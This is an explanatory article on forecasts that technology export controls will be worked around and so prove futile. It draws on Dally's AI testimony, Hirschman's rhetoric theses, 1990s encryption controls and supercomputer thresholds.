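# Forecasts of technical workarounds as an argument that regulation is futile

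## What it means to say a control will be worked around

Governments sometimes try to keep a technology from certain people, or to slow its spread, by requiring export licences, forbidding sales to named buyers, or setting rules for anyone who builds a system above some level of performance. Opponents often reply that such a control will fail because its targets will get what they want some other way. A *workaround* is any means, lawful or unlawful, of getting what a control withholds or an adequate substitute for it. A *futility forecast* is a prediction that, because of workarounds, a control will make no meaningful difference to its goal.

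Bill Dally, chief scientist of the American chip designer Nvidia, made one such forecast to a US Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023. In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (2023), he wrote that cooperation on rules for AI must come "with the participation of every major power, or it will not be effective". He gave two reasons. The first was that developers publish their algorithms and anyone can send software anywhere in the world, so "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". The second was that no country controls a "chokepoint", because developers abroad can build on computing platforms from companies outside the United States. He granted that American platforms might currently be the cheapest to run and easiest to use.

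In the same testimony, Dally supported licences for AI services in high-risk fields such as medicine, and his forecast was about rules that some major powers do not join. His reasoning is still typical of industry witnesses at *Oversight of AI*, the series of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 at which he spoke. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the transcripts, found that these witnesses frequently described the development of AI as unavoidable.

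### Four claims in one

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is short:

1. People beyond the control's reach make the controlled thing, or could make it, or already hold copies of it.
2. The control's targets can therefore get it, or something as good.
3. So the control will make no meaningful difference to its goal.

The conclusion does not follow yet. To reach it, a forecaster has to establish four separate claims:

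- A workaround exists.
- People can have it in adequate quality and quantity.
- The people whom the control targets will actually use it.
- Their using it defeats the control's goal within the time that matters.

The first claim is easy to support, since one foreign product brochure, download page or smuggler is enough. Dally's testimony supports it strongly, because published algorithms and foreign chip companies existed in 2023. His testimony offers little support for the second claim. He called the foreign platforms "viable" but gave no figures for their speed or for how many anyone could buy. His statement that companies in every country were competing to build AI tools bears on the third claim in a general way, but he said nothing about the time that matters.

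People easily mistake a list of possible evasions for evidence of the third claim. In The American Prospect, the economist Albert Hirschman described how American welfare reformers wanted to collect child support by withholding it from the absent parent's wages, as Wisconsin already did. Somebody circulated a memorandum of everything fathers might do in response, including taking jobs off the books, pressing the woman to have an abortion, and moving to another state under a new name and social security number. Hirschman thought the long list was worth having, but wrote that one learns "very little about their likely incidence" from imagining such reactions. Some fathers would do these things, but evidence was needed to determine how many.

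Hirschman added in the same article that nobody can foresee every remedy for a policy's failures, just as reformers cannot foresee every failure. This bears on the fourth claim, because an agency that finds buyers using a loophole may close it. A futility forecast based only on the rule as first written therefore assumes that the regulator will not respond.

### Three usual routes

The simplest workaround is to buy from another supplier. *Foreign availability* is the existence of comparable products from suppliers outside the controlling country, in enough quantity to defeat the control. People debating controls tend to overlook the last condition. A foreign supplier may be small, a generation behind, or unable to take new orders for two years, and its own government may join the control. Where no such supplier exists, the target country can try to build its own industry. That may take a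 few programmers some months for software, but advanced chips require factories, specialised machines and people with experience running them.

A second way around a control is to need less of what it restricts. An *efficiency gain* is an improvement in software or method that gets the same result from less *compute*, the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers who are short of chips have a strong reason to look for one. If a new method halves the compute a model needs, a developer with half the chips can still train it. Efficiency gains also weaken any rule with a *threshold*, a level of performance or compute above which the rule applies, because developers can build a model as capable as those the lawmakers had in mind without crossing the threshold. The gain may not help a developer catch up with a rival, since the rival can often use it too.

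Software can be copied freely, without a factory or a clever method. One copy of a program can become a million at almost no cost, so quantity is hardly an obstacle. Opponents of export controls on encryption software relied on this fact long before anyone applied it to AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, did so in a 1998 paper. The modern form is the model with *open weights*: the developer publishes the trained numerical parameters, anyone can download and run them, and no authority can call the copies back. But copying provides only the released model, not later ones, and whoever downloads a large model still needs chips to run it. If the developer keeps the weights private, a competitor may turn to *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, though the resulting imitation can fall short of the original.

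### What the control is for

The fourth claim refers to the control's goal, and controls have different goals. A government may want to prevent an outcome altogether (*denial*) or make it come later (*delay*). It may also want only to raise the price its target pays or cut the quantity its target gets.

The significance of evasion depends on whether a control is meant to deny, delay, raise costs or reduce quantity. If the goal is denial, a single success can be enough to defeat it. For example, a policy meant to keep a certain program from a hostile intelligence service forever has failed once the service gets one copied disk. The same disk is weak evidence against a policy of delay unless we know when the service got it, because supporters of delay expect the target to get the program eventually. If the goal is to raise costs, smuggling can even count in the control's favour. A buyer who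 pays a middleman twice the list price and goes without the manufacturer's repairs and support is bearing the cost that the government hoped to impose. If the goal is to reduce quantity, reports of individual shipments, however well documented, cannot show whether the control has worked without a total and a figure to compare it with.

The same criticism applies to governments. If an official says a control is meant to deny access, then says after the first smuggling scandal that it was only ever meant to delay access, the official has made the policy very hard to fault.

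The effect of a control is measured against the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without it. In an invented example, a buyer would have bought 1,000,000 advanced chips in a year without a control. Under the control, the buyer gets 150,000 of the forbidden chips by *diversion*, the movement of controlled goods to a forbidden user through smuggling or third countries, and the equivalent of another 250,000 from domestic makers. The evasion is easy to see, because reporters can photograph the smuggled chips and the domestic makers can hold launch events. Yet the buyer has the equivalent of 400,000 chips instead of 1,000,000, a 60% drop in supply.

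The estimated effect of the control depends on how many chips the buyer would have had without it. If the buyer had wanted only 500,000 chips, 400,000 is a shortfall of 20%. If the domestic makers would have produced 100,000 of their 250,000 chips anyway, on top of the million imports, the buyer would have had 1,100,000 without the control, and the fall to 400,000 is about 64%.

The 60% figure is also not enough to judge whether the control worked, because that depends on what the control was for. If 50,000 chips are enough to train a model of the kind the government feared, the control has failed as denial, but it has still greatly limited how many such models the buyer can train or how many customers it can serve with them. Whether the control worked as a delay depends on later years. If domestic output doubled annually while diversion and demand stayed flat, the buyer would have 650,000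 chips in the second year and 1,150,000 in the third, which would end the shortage. A forecaster who had predicted in year one that the control would fail could claim to be right in year three, and a supporter could reply that two years of shortage were the purpose.

### Hirschman's three theses and their critics

Futility is an old objection to reform in general. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, Hirschman (1988) identified it as one of three arguments that conservatives made against the civil rights of the French Revolution, the extension of the vote, and the welfare state. He developed the scheme in a 1991 book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. The *futility thesis* holds that an attempt at change alters only the surface of society and leaves its deep structures as they were. The *perversity thesis* holds that the attempt will produce the exact opposite of what it aims for. The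 *jeopardy thesis* holds that a reform may be desirable in itself but endangers an earlier and more precious achievement.

*How to Strangle Democracy While Pretending to Engage in It* (Lozada, 2022) identifies all three arguments in the American gun debate. Opponents of gun laws argue that restrictions would leave only criminals with guns (perversity), that the country already has too many guns for restrictions to matter (futility), and that gun control threatens constitutional rights (jeopardy). For a ban on chip exports, the perversity argument would be that the ban builds up the foreign chip industry it is meant to hold back. A jeopardy argument might be that the ban costs domestic chip companies the revenue that pays for their research.

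The futility arguments that Hirschman wrote about rested on something like laws of society, which makes them harder to test than some forecasts of workarounds. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, recalls the Italian social scientists of the late nineteenth century who insisted that democratic institutions would never change the age-old subordination of the many to the few. It is hard to know what observation would have changed their minds. But people can check a forecast that buyers will turn to a particular foreign supplier by counting what its factory ships. Dally's claim about foreign competitors is likewise easier to test than his claim about the genie.

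Hirschman thought it was difficult to maintain both that a reform will have no effect (futility) and that it will have a strong effect in the wrong direction (perversity), and he observed that different critics generally make the two arguments. A hostile reviewer in Chronicles illustrated his reasoning with welfare payments, which must reach the poor if they are to distort poor people's decisions, whereas under the futility argument, the money goes elsewhere. The reviewer answered that both can happen in practice, because some of the money goes to middle-class administrators and the rest is enough to change behaviour without lifting anyone out of poverty.

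The reviewer's point is partly right for technology controls. A control might withhold little of importance this year and still frighten a foreign government into paying for an industry that will matter in ten years. But anyone who argues that a control spurs foreign production *by creating a shortage* has conceded that it restricts supply for a time. If equally good substitutes were already on sale in quantity, buyers would hardly notice the control, and no shortage would drive them to build their own.

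Hirschman came to see that reformers have habits of argument that match those of conservatives, and he described them in a chapter he had not planned to write. The reformers' counterpart to the perversity argument is the claim that disaster is close and any delay would be fatal. Their counterpart to the futility argument is the claim that history is on their side, so resistance is useless. They also assume that all good things go together, whereas conservatives see one reform endangering another. Santiago Gerchunoff, in his prologue to the Spanish edition, *La retórica reaccionaria* (2021), recounts that Hirschman tried to change "reaction" in the title to "intransigence" after the manuscript was finished. The American editor refused, thinking "intransigence" too strange for the average reader.

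People on more than one side of the AI debate argue that regulation is futile. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey written to answer people who doubt that AI is dangerous, lists among their objections the claim that nobody can control research or ban AI. It also rejects the idea that regulation will prevent the problem, arguing that laws against hacking, computer viruses and spam have performed poorly. That is also a futility argument, and it has the usual gap, because the amount of spam people receive under the law does not show how much they would receive without it.

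The most important reply to Hirschman is that naming a pattern of argument does not refute any instance of it. David Gordon made this reply in the Mises Review's *Tea for One* (1996). Even if conservatives have always used the same three arguments, Gordon wrote, nothing follows about whether a particular one is sound, and he quoted Hirschman admitting this. He added that a critic who accepts a proposal's aim can say little except that the proposal will not achieve it, so almost any such objection fits one of Hirschman's headings. Gordon is right, and so an argument by Dally or anyone else cannot be dismissed just because it fits Hirschman's scheme. People have predicted futility since the 1790s, but that is at most a reason to ask for the evidence.

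Dunn was friendlier to the book and drew a lesson more useful for judging forecasts. He wrote that the three arguments can easily be misapplied but can also convey the most urgent warnings. A claim of futility is easy to believe, which helps it persuade, but it is a much weaker reason not to act than a prediction of harm. Even if a futility forecast is entirely correct and the control achieves nothing, a government might still try it if doing so had no drawbacks. To argue against the control, an opponent must also show that it has drawbacks, such as lost sales, paperwork or reduced freedom, and this requires separate evidence.

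### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast can be useful without being precise, but nobody can check it afterwards unless it includes a date, a quantity and a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the control. Without a date, the forecaster can always say the workaround is still coming. Without a quantity, a single smuggled crate can count as proof. Without a counterfactual, both sides can cite the same 400,000 chips as evidence that they were right.

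Dally's statement that rules without every major power "will not be effective" has none of the three. A version that could be scored, again invented, is that by the end of the second year, buyers in the target country will be getting at least 90% of the compute they would have had without the control. In the example above, they get 650,000 chips out of a million that year, so this forecast is wrong. The same forecast for the third year would have been right.

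The counterfactual, what buyers would have bought without the control, is the hardest part to establish because nobody observes it. Analysts can estimate it from orders placed before the control, the earlier trend in purchases, or what similar buyers elsewhere bought. Each method has faults. For instance, buyers who see a control coming tend to stockpile, which inflates the last months of the trend and makes the later fall look steeper than it is. It helps if forecasters name the baseline in advance, including supporters who predict that a control will gain two years.

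## Encryption export controls, 1992 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, American software companies wanted to build it into ordinary programs and sell them worldwide. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, wanted to slow the spread of encryption abroad. Opponents of the export controls predicted that the controls would fail because foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere. They supported this forecast with counts of foreign products, which a committee of experts examined in 1996.

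### The Munitions List and the 40-bit limit

Until the end of 1996, most encryption was on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. According to *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter in the National Research Council committee's report on cryptography policy, the department could refuse a licence on general grounds of national interest and take as long as it liked, and no court could review its decision. For goods on the Commerce Department's list of civilian products with military uses, officials had 120 days to decide and could refuse only on specific grounds. By law, they also had to consider whether foreign suppliers offered an equivalent. This requirement also covered computers.

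In 1992, the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on an easier export route for mass-market software. A company could export a program under the Commerce Department's rules if it used the RC2 or RC4 algorithm with a 40-bit key. The committee could find no analytical basis for the number 40 and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Encryption of any strength could be exported if it was made solely for banking transactions, and the State Department generally granted licences for stronger products to American-controlled firms abroad. Nobody needed permission to import encryption into the United States or use it there, whatever its strength.

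The Congressional Research Service's 2001 history of the policy, *Encryption Technology*, describes the later changes. In December 1996, the government raised the limit to 56 bits and moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. In return, exporters of 56-bit products had to develop *key recovery* within two years. In this system, a third party holds a spare key that the police can obtain with legal authority. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. In September 1998, the government announced that it would drop the key recovery condition for 56-bit products, except for exports to seven countries it classed as terrorist. That December, it also allowed exports of stronger products to subsidiaries of American companies and to certain customers, including banks, health facilities and online merchants.

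### What key length does

A key is a string of binary digits (bits). A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles that number. The US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), which companies around the world had adopted, uses a 56-bit key, which has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possible values. Someone who knows the algorithm but not the key can use a brute-force search, trying one value after another until the message becomes readable.

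In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a custom-built machine that cost less than $250,000 and tried more than 88 billion keys a second. The machine found the key after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. Trying all of them would have taken about nine and a half days. At the same speed, trying every 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds, and trying every 128-bit key would take roughly 10^20 years.

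The 40-bit limit already looked weak by 1995. The National Research Council reports that in the summer of that year a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also took eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer. Because the cost of a search kept falling, a threshold fixed in 1992 gave foreign customers less protection every year. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Cracking DES* reports that by January 1999 the foundation's machine and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers on the Internet could together find a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

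Still, the difference between 40 and 56 bits mattered a great deal to anyone who wanted to read a lot of traffic, such as an intelligence agency, even though neither key length was safe for a single valuable secret. On average, a search finds the key after trying half the possibilities. A machine like EFF's could open roughly 14,000 messages a day if each had its own 40-bit key, but only about 77 a year if each had its own 56-bit key.

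### Counting foreign products

Opponents of the controls tried to show that buyers abroad could already get DES, or something stronger, from suppliers outside the United States. *Testimony by Stephen T. Walker* (Walker, 1993) gave a House subcommittee early results from a count of foreign encryption products that the Software Publishers Association had commissioned. Walker spoke for the association and was also president of Trusted Information Systems, a security company with several products that the controls affected.

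The researchers gathered product literature, trade articles and replies to requests they posted on the Internet, and telephoned vendors to clarify details. They left out voice and fax encryption. They confirmed that 58 of the foreign programs and software kits with DES were available, and ordered and received DES products from four countries. Trusted Information Systems continued the survey until December 1997. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues then updated it at George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export* (1999).

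| Date of count | Foreign products | Countries | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | 264 | 21 | 123 products used DES |
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 281 products used DES |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 | At least 167 products used algorithms stronger than DES |

For the 1999 update, Hoffman and colleagues posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, which supplied most of the new entries. Their method makes the growth hard to interpret, because a new entry might be a new product or an old one they had missed. Mexico's total, for instance, rose from one to six after the team found five products from a single company founded in 1996. The figure of 167 is also more informative than 805, because although a foreign product with plain DES was better than a 40-bit American export, EFF had shown by 1999 that a small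 organisation could break DES.

Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition of more than 100 companies and organisations that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 work. The funding gives more reason to question what the researchers chose to measure than whether the products existed, since the report lists them by name and anyone could check. A list of products doesn't show sales or user numbers, so a program with ten customers counts as much as one with ten million. Hoffman and colleagues suggested combining their list with economic measures in future research. Other researchers repeated the count in 2016.

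Government officials had objected from the start that the availability of foreign products didn't mean people were using them. In July 1993, one told a federal advisory board that it was not enough to show that foreign products existed, and that somebody should assess their effect on the market. Walker replied that the Commerce Department, in similar cases, asked only whether foreign products existed. Walker may have been right about the department's practice, but the official had the stronger argument about whether the controls were working.

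The same disagreement came up on 10 June 1999, the day Hoffman's team published its update, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing (printed as *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade*, 2002). William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, agreed that 128-bit encryption was available abroad and would soon be widely available, but said people used it much less than the number of products suggested. Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, added that foreign products were often less secure than advertised and harder to use. Neither gave figures in public. A New York Times article in the hearing record noted that the new survey offered no evidence of actual use either.

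Hoffman and colleagues' profiles of nine foreign companies showed that customers were paying for some workarounds, which is much stronger evidence than a brochure. One of the companies was Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994. An advisory subcommittee to the US government had reported in 1998 that Brokat entered the Internet banking market by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and that it had won half of the European market. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that routed a 40-bit export browser's traffic through added software with 128-bit encryption.

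But Brokat's success also implies that the controls had deprived German banks of something they wanted. The US government was mainly concerned about other users of encryption. It had long made exceptions for banks, and McNamara's examples of NSA targets were terrorists, weapons proliferators and drug traffickers.

### The Cato Institute's forecast

Henry Wolfe, who taught computer security at the University of Otago in New Zealand, made the period's plainest forecast that regulation would be futile. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a Cato Institute paper, Wolfe (1998) wrote, "Export controls do not and cannot work." He also said that the genie was out of the bottle, as Dally did 25 years later.

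Wolfe argued first that no country has a monopoly on mathematics. Researchers in Switzerland had developed IDEA, a 128-bit encryption algorithm that cryptographers had examined closely and trusted, and its source code was free to download. Russia had an algorithm with a 256-bit key. Two Finnish companies sold strong encryption products for Windows, and New Zealanders had devised two systems that let people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. He thought criminals planning serious crimes would find and use the strongest products, since they would hardly worry about breaking encryption rules.

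This argument had a weakness. By his own figure, more than 80% of the software used overseas came from the United States, so foreign encryption would be of limited use if it did not work well with American programs. He responded with the example of the Netscape browser. On 31 March 1998, Netscape published its browser's source code under the name Mozilla, leaving out the encryption routines so that the export controls did not apply. Nine Australian and three British developers formed a group to put strong encryption back. They had a Linux version, called Cryptozilla, ready 15 hours after the release, and versions for Windows and other systems followed. Anyone in the world could then download a browser with 128-bit encryption.

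The example is very strong evidence that a good workaround existed and could be copied without limit. However, Wolfe gave no number of downloads, and he dismissed as "ridiculous" the idea that foreign users would not bother to look for stronger encryption, although his argument needed evidence on that point. The workaround also depended on Netscape's decision to publish its code, which came six years after the 40-bit agreement, so it could not undo any delay before then.

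Wolfe also undercut his conclusion by conceding that the controls limited the quality of American encryption and discouraged manufacturers from building it into word processors and network software. If most of the world's software was American, the controls had a large effect on the software most people had on their computers.

### What the National Research Council found

The National Research Council's expert committee had examined this effect two years before Wolfe wrote. Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, chaired it, and its members came from law, intelligence and computer science. After talking to senior officials, the committee concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread and use of strong encryption, and to let the government watch and influence what companies developed, since companies had to show officials their products to get a licence. Senior intelligence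 officials accepted that their ability to read foreign communications would decline in the long run whatever they did, so the official goal was to delay strong encryption rather than block it permanently.

The committee judged that the controls had had "a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". It gave three reasons. American companies were selling less encryption abroad because of the controls, as the companies themselves complained. Those companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales. And very few foreign companies offered *integrated* products, meaning general programs such as word processors with encryption built in. A separate government study had found no general-purpose software with encryption from any manufacturer outside the United States.

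Integration mattered because most people use whatever encryption comes with the programs they buy for other reasons. The committee accepted that foreign suppliers were "many and varied" and that probably hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption from the Internet. But separate security programs were less convenient, so people used them less. Large companies, which drove most software sales, were unlikely to rely on a free program with no established vendor behind it.

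The committee also assessed the quality of the foreign products, using brochures and manuals that Trusted Information Systems had collected. A British product accepted keys of a single character. A Danish one made its DES key from eight typed characters, so a user who typed only lower-case letters would have one of 26^8, or about 209 billion, possible keys, fewer than a 40-bit key allows. These were the faults visible in the makers' own sales material. Trusted Information Systems had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained a physical copy, such as a disk or circuit board, of fewer than 10% of them.

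American security programs were not necessarily better than foreign ones. The committee cited a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography who tested eight popular American programs and got into the protected files of four in less than two hours. This supports the surveyors' claim that foreign quality was comparable. But a product can match its American rivals and still be easy for the NSA to break. Comparable quality therefore meant that American firms had foreign competitors, but the controls could still have been achieving their goal.

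Some of the committee's findings supported the critics. Major powers, like the United States, designed their own encryption systems, and some foreign targets already had encryption that was unbreakable in practice. Controls on American products could not affect these systems. American companies could also get round the rules legally. They could sell a program without encryption to a friendly foreign firm, which could add the encryption and resell it, or they could work with an independent partner abroad. RSA Data Security, for example, had announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software.

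Supporters' favourite evidence for the controls was that few people abroad used encryption. The committee pointed out that few people in the United States used it either, although nothing restricted them. Low use abroad might therefore come from indifference to security, and the committee thought a combination of indifference and the controls was the most likely explanation.

But American use is an unreliable guide to what would have happened without the export controls, because they also affected the home market. Companies disliked making two versions of a program, and about half of their sales were abroad. Netscape let people download only its weak export version, and most Americans used it because downloading was easier than buying the stronger version in a box. The committee concluded that the controls had weakened many integrated products sold in the United States. Attacks that exploited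 leftover export-grade encryption came many years later. Without the controls, use might have been higher both in the United States and abroad, so comparing the two probably understates their effect.

Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and somebody else posted it on the Internet. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for possible export violations from 1993 and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. The committee judged such leaks by their scale, reasoning that two copies of an encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security but 20 million might. It applied similar reasoning to a ruling that critics had mocked, which allowed the export of a cryptography textbook but not of a disk containing the same source code. Typing in the code took effort and allowed mistakes, so the ban on the disk was still one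 obstacle among several. By 1998, a Swiss company had used a printed book to develop its own version of PGP without technical help from the American owner, and a Dutch firm was selling it.

At the 1999 Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Senator John Ashcroft asked whether terrorists could buy encryption from Siemens in Germany and use it to communicate with the United States without breaking American law. Reinsch said they could. He explained that the policy was meant to influence what most of the market used, and that a determined terrorist could find a way round it. McNamara said the government could deal with individual cases but was worried about "ubiquitous encryption". This was consistent with what the committee had said about PGP, and it meant that the policy's aim was to limit how widely encryption was used. It was also awkward for officials who had defended the controls by talking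 about terrorists.

The committee's "nontrivial" is no easier to test than Wolfe's "cannot work", because the committee did not estimate how many months the controls had gained or how many more people would have used encryption without them. Its reasoning about integrated products is still stronger evidence than the product counts, because it explains what ordinary buyers would do and why. That reasoning, however, applied to conditions in 1996. In another chapter, *Policy Options for the Future* (1996), the National Research Council committee rejected complete removal of the controls in the short term but forecast that keeping them even as effective as they were would become "increasingly difficult".

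### The relaxation of January 2000

In June 1999, Clinton administration officials told the Senate that looser rules on encryption exports would harm national security. In September, the administration announced that it would allow exports of encryption with keys of any length, with some exceptions, without requiring key recovery. The Commerce Department issued the rules in January 2000.

Companies had been pressing for looser controls for years. The Congressional Research Service lists Microsoft, America Online and the National Rifle Association among the members of Americans for Computer Privacy. A House bill to loosen the controls had 257 sponsors in 1999, well over half the chamber. Five committees then produced conflicting versions, some of which gave the president more power to restrict exports, and Congress passed none of them. Industry groups had welcomed the 56-bit rules of 1998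 but said they didn't go far enough, since 56-bit encryption had already been publicly broken.

The industry's main complaint was lost sales. One institute estimated that the policy would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The National Research Council had been unable to determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum. Lost sales are also ambiguous evidence that the controls were futile. The controls failed with a customer who bought strong encryption from a German firm instead but worked with one who did without, and the industry's totals did not separate these cases.

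Lawsuits could also have forced the government to give up controls on published code, however well the controls worked. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program, and in April 1996 a federal judge held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. A similar challenge by Philip Karn, who wanted to export the textbook's disk, had failed in another court a month earlier. By June 1999, a federal appeals court had ruled against the government in Bernstein's case, but the Justice Department was considering a further appeal and said the rules remained in force, even for Bernstein's own software.

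Foreign competition did persuade some people. Senator John Kerry told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had hoped the controls would slow the spread of encryption but had changed his mind as foreign products multiplied, and he cited the new count of 805. He also argued that the country was safer if the world used American technology. That argument is about harm, and it would hold even if the controls were delaying encryption. The expert committee had made a related perversity claim in 1996, when it warned that the controls might help foreign competitors over whom the US government would have less influence.

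Reinsch disputed the argument that the availability of foreign encryption products made American controls futile. By that reasoning, he said, the United States would have no controls on machine tools, biotoxins or the ingredients of chemical weapons. He also pointed out that other governments were moving closer to the American position. In December 1998, the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, had agreed to close a loophole for mass-market encryption software and to review exports of products with keys longer than 64 bits. Members could still approve these exports, so the agreement did not guarantee that foreign suppliers would face the same limits as American ones. Even so, any forecast that controls would fail because of foreign countries' rules in 1998 had to allow for changes in those rules.

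Officials who believed the controls had held back encryption for most of the 1990s could still have wanted to end them in 2000, because online shops and banks by then needed the protection and each year of delay did more harm than the last. Officials who thought the controls had never worked would also have chosen to end them.

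## Supercomputer export controls, 1993 to 2002

During the encryption debate, the US government was also trying to keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons designers. An engineer can get around such a control by linking many ordinary computers, none of which needs an export licence, to run one large calculation, though this is harder than copying a program. Experts predicted in the mid-1990s that this and other advances would gradually make the control ineffective, and by 2000 they largely had. In 2001, American computer companies used a much more specific forecast, about one type of machine, to get the control loosened. The forecast proved wrong within months.

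### A threshold that kept rising

Weapons laboratories use supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions, and engineers use them to design submarines and stealth aircraft. The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to restrict exports of the fastest machines. Johnston (1998) wrote in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that the system worked until the mid- to late 1980s. It was hard to acquire a supercomputer secretly and keep it running because the machines were large, manufacturers built few of them, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help long after delivery.

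By 1993, export controls on supercomputers depended on a performance threshold, as controls on AI chips later would. Manufacturers rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from the hardware's design rather than measured on real work. From 1996, the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above the threshold to the third tier, which included China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan, and could sell almost no such computers to the fourth, which included Iran and Iraq.

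| Date | Control level (MTOPS), from 1996 for the third tier |
|---|---|
| 1993 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The export control threshold rose almost a thousandfold because ordinary computers kept improving. By August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, at least twice the level that defined a supercomputer in 1994. This improvement alone did not make the control futile, because the fastest machines were improving too.

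### What linked computers can and cannot do

A *cluster* is a group of linked computers that share a job. Its builder connects workstations or personal computers through a network and installs software that divides the job among them and collects the results. Some of this software was free on the Internet by 1995.

How well a cluster works depends mainly on how often its computers have to exchange results. In ray tracing, which produces an image by following simulated rays of light, each computer can work on its own part of the picture, so 16 computers finish nearly 16 times as fast as one. Weather forecasting is harder to divide. The program splits the atmosphere into cells and calculates how they change in short time steps. Each cell affects its neighbours, so the computers must exchange data after every step.

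In an invented example, one computer needs 16 seconds for each time step. Sixteen computers do the calculation in one second but then spend another second exchanging data, so the cluster is 8 times as fast as one computer. Quadrupling the cluster to 64 computers cuts the calculation to a quarter of a second, but if the exchange still takes a second, the cluster is only 12.8 times as fast as one computer. A supercomputer with 64 processors of the same speed and connections 50 times faster would need 0.27 seconds, making it about 59 times as fast as one computer.

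The gap in the example is realistic for the period. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, reported that the networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside integrated machines. It cited tests collected by Timothy Mattson of Intel's supercomputer division. Many clusters got faster as computers were added, up to 8 or 12, but few gained much beyond that, and clusters could not compete on weather prediction. Intel sold integrated supercomputers and so had an interest in the result, but Mattson also listed several problems on which clusters had beaten one processor of a Cray C90 supercomputer.

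Clusters had improved considerably by February 2000, when analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reviewed them. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes the analysts' findings. Clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best integrated parallel machines, and linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost. Universities around the world were teaching the necessary programming.

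Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that running a cluster was harder than building one. Supercomputer manufacturers supplied software to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between the computers, their disks and the archive, but the staff of a home-made cluster had to do this by hand. The Livermore analysts thought that because skilled labour was plentiful and cheap in China and India, this would be less of a problem there than in the United States.

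Cheap labour does not help with problems that nobody can split into parts, or with battlefield uses that need immediate answers. Industry experts told GAO that the whole market for computers suited to problems clusters could not handle was about 300 machines a year. A control on those machines might still have worked.

### The Stanford framework

Goodman and his co-authors wanted a repeatable way to choose the threshold. They argued that export controls on supercomputers make sense only if three premises hold:

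1. Some problems of great importance to national security require a supercomputer.
2. Countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue those problems.
3. Supercomputers have features that let governments control them effectively.

The third premise gives a *lower bound* for the threshold. This bound is the performance of the best computer that governments cannot control, or of the best one that countries of concern can get from their own or other non-Western makers, whichever is higher. The first premise gives an *upper bound*. To find it, the researchers asked people who worked on military projects for the least powerful computer that could do the job, then looked for the lowest requirement above the lower bound. A higher threshold would remove controls on the computers needed for that job. If ordinary computers improve until they can do every important military job,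 no useful threshold remains.

Goodman and colleagues treated controllability as a matter of degree. A computer is harder to control if it is small, cheap and old enough to have a second-hand market, if dealers rather than the manufacturer sell it, if thousands are in use, and if customers can upgrade it themselves. In 1994, for example, a Silicon Graphics machine cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the maximum of 18. A customer could buy the small version without a supercomputer licence and add processors later. The researchers assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they first went on sale.

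On this basis, they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and forecast that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000. They found one group of military uses that started at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. By these figures, ordinary computers would be powerful enough for the least demanding uses in the first group by 1997 and in the second by the end of the decade.

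The researchers agreed that nobody could control a cluster made of ordinary parts, but clusters did not determine the lower bound, because an integrated computer with the same rating could do more kinds of work. Setting the threshold by what clusters could reach would have removed controls on machines more useful than clusters.

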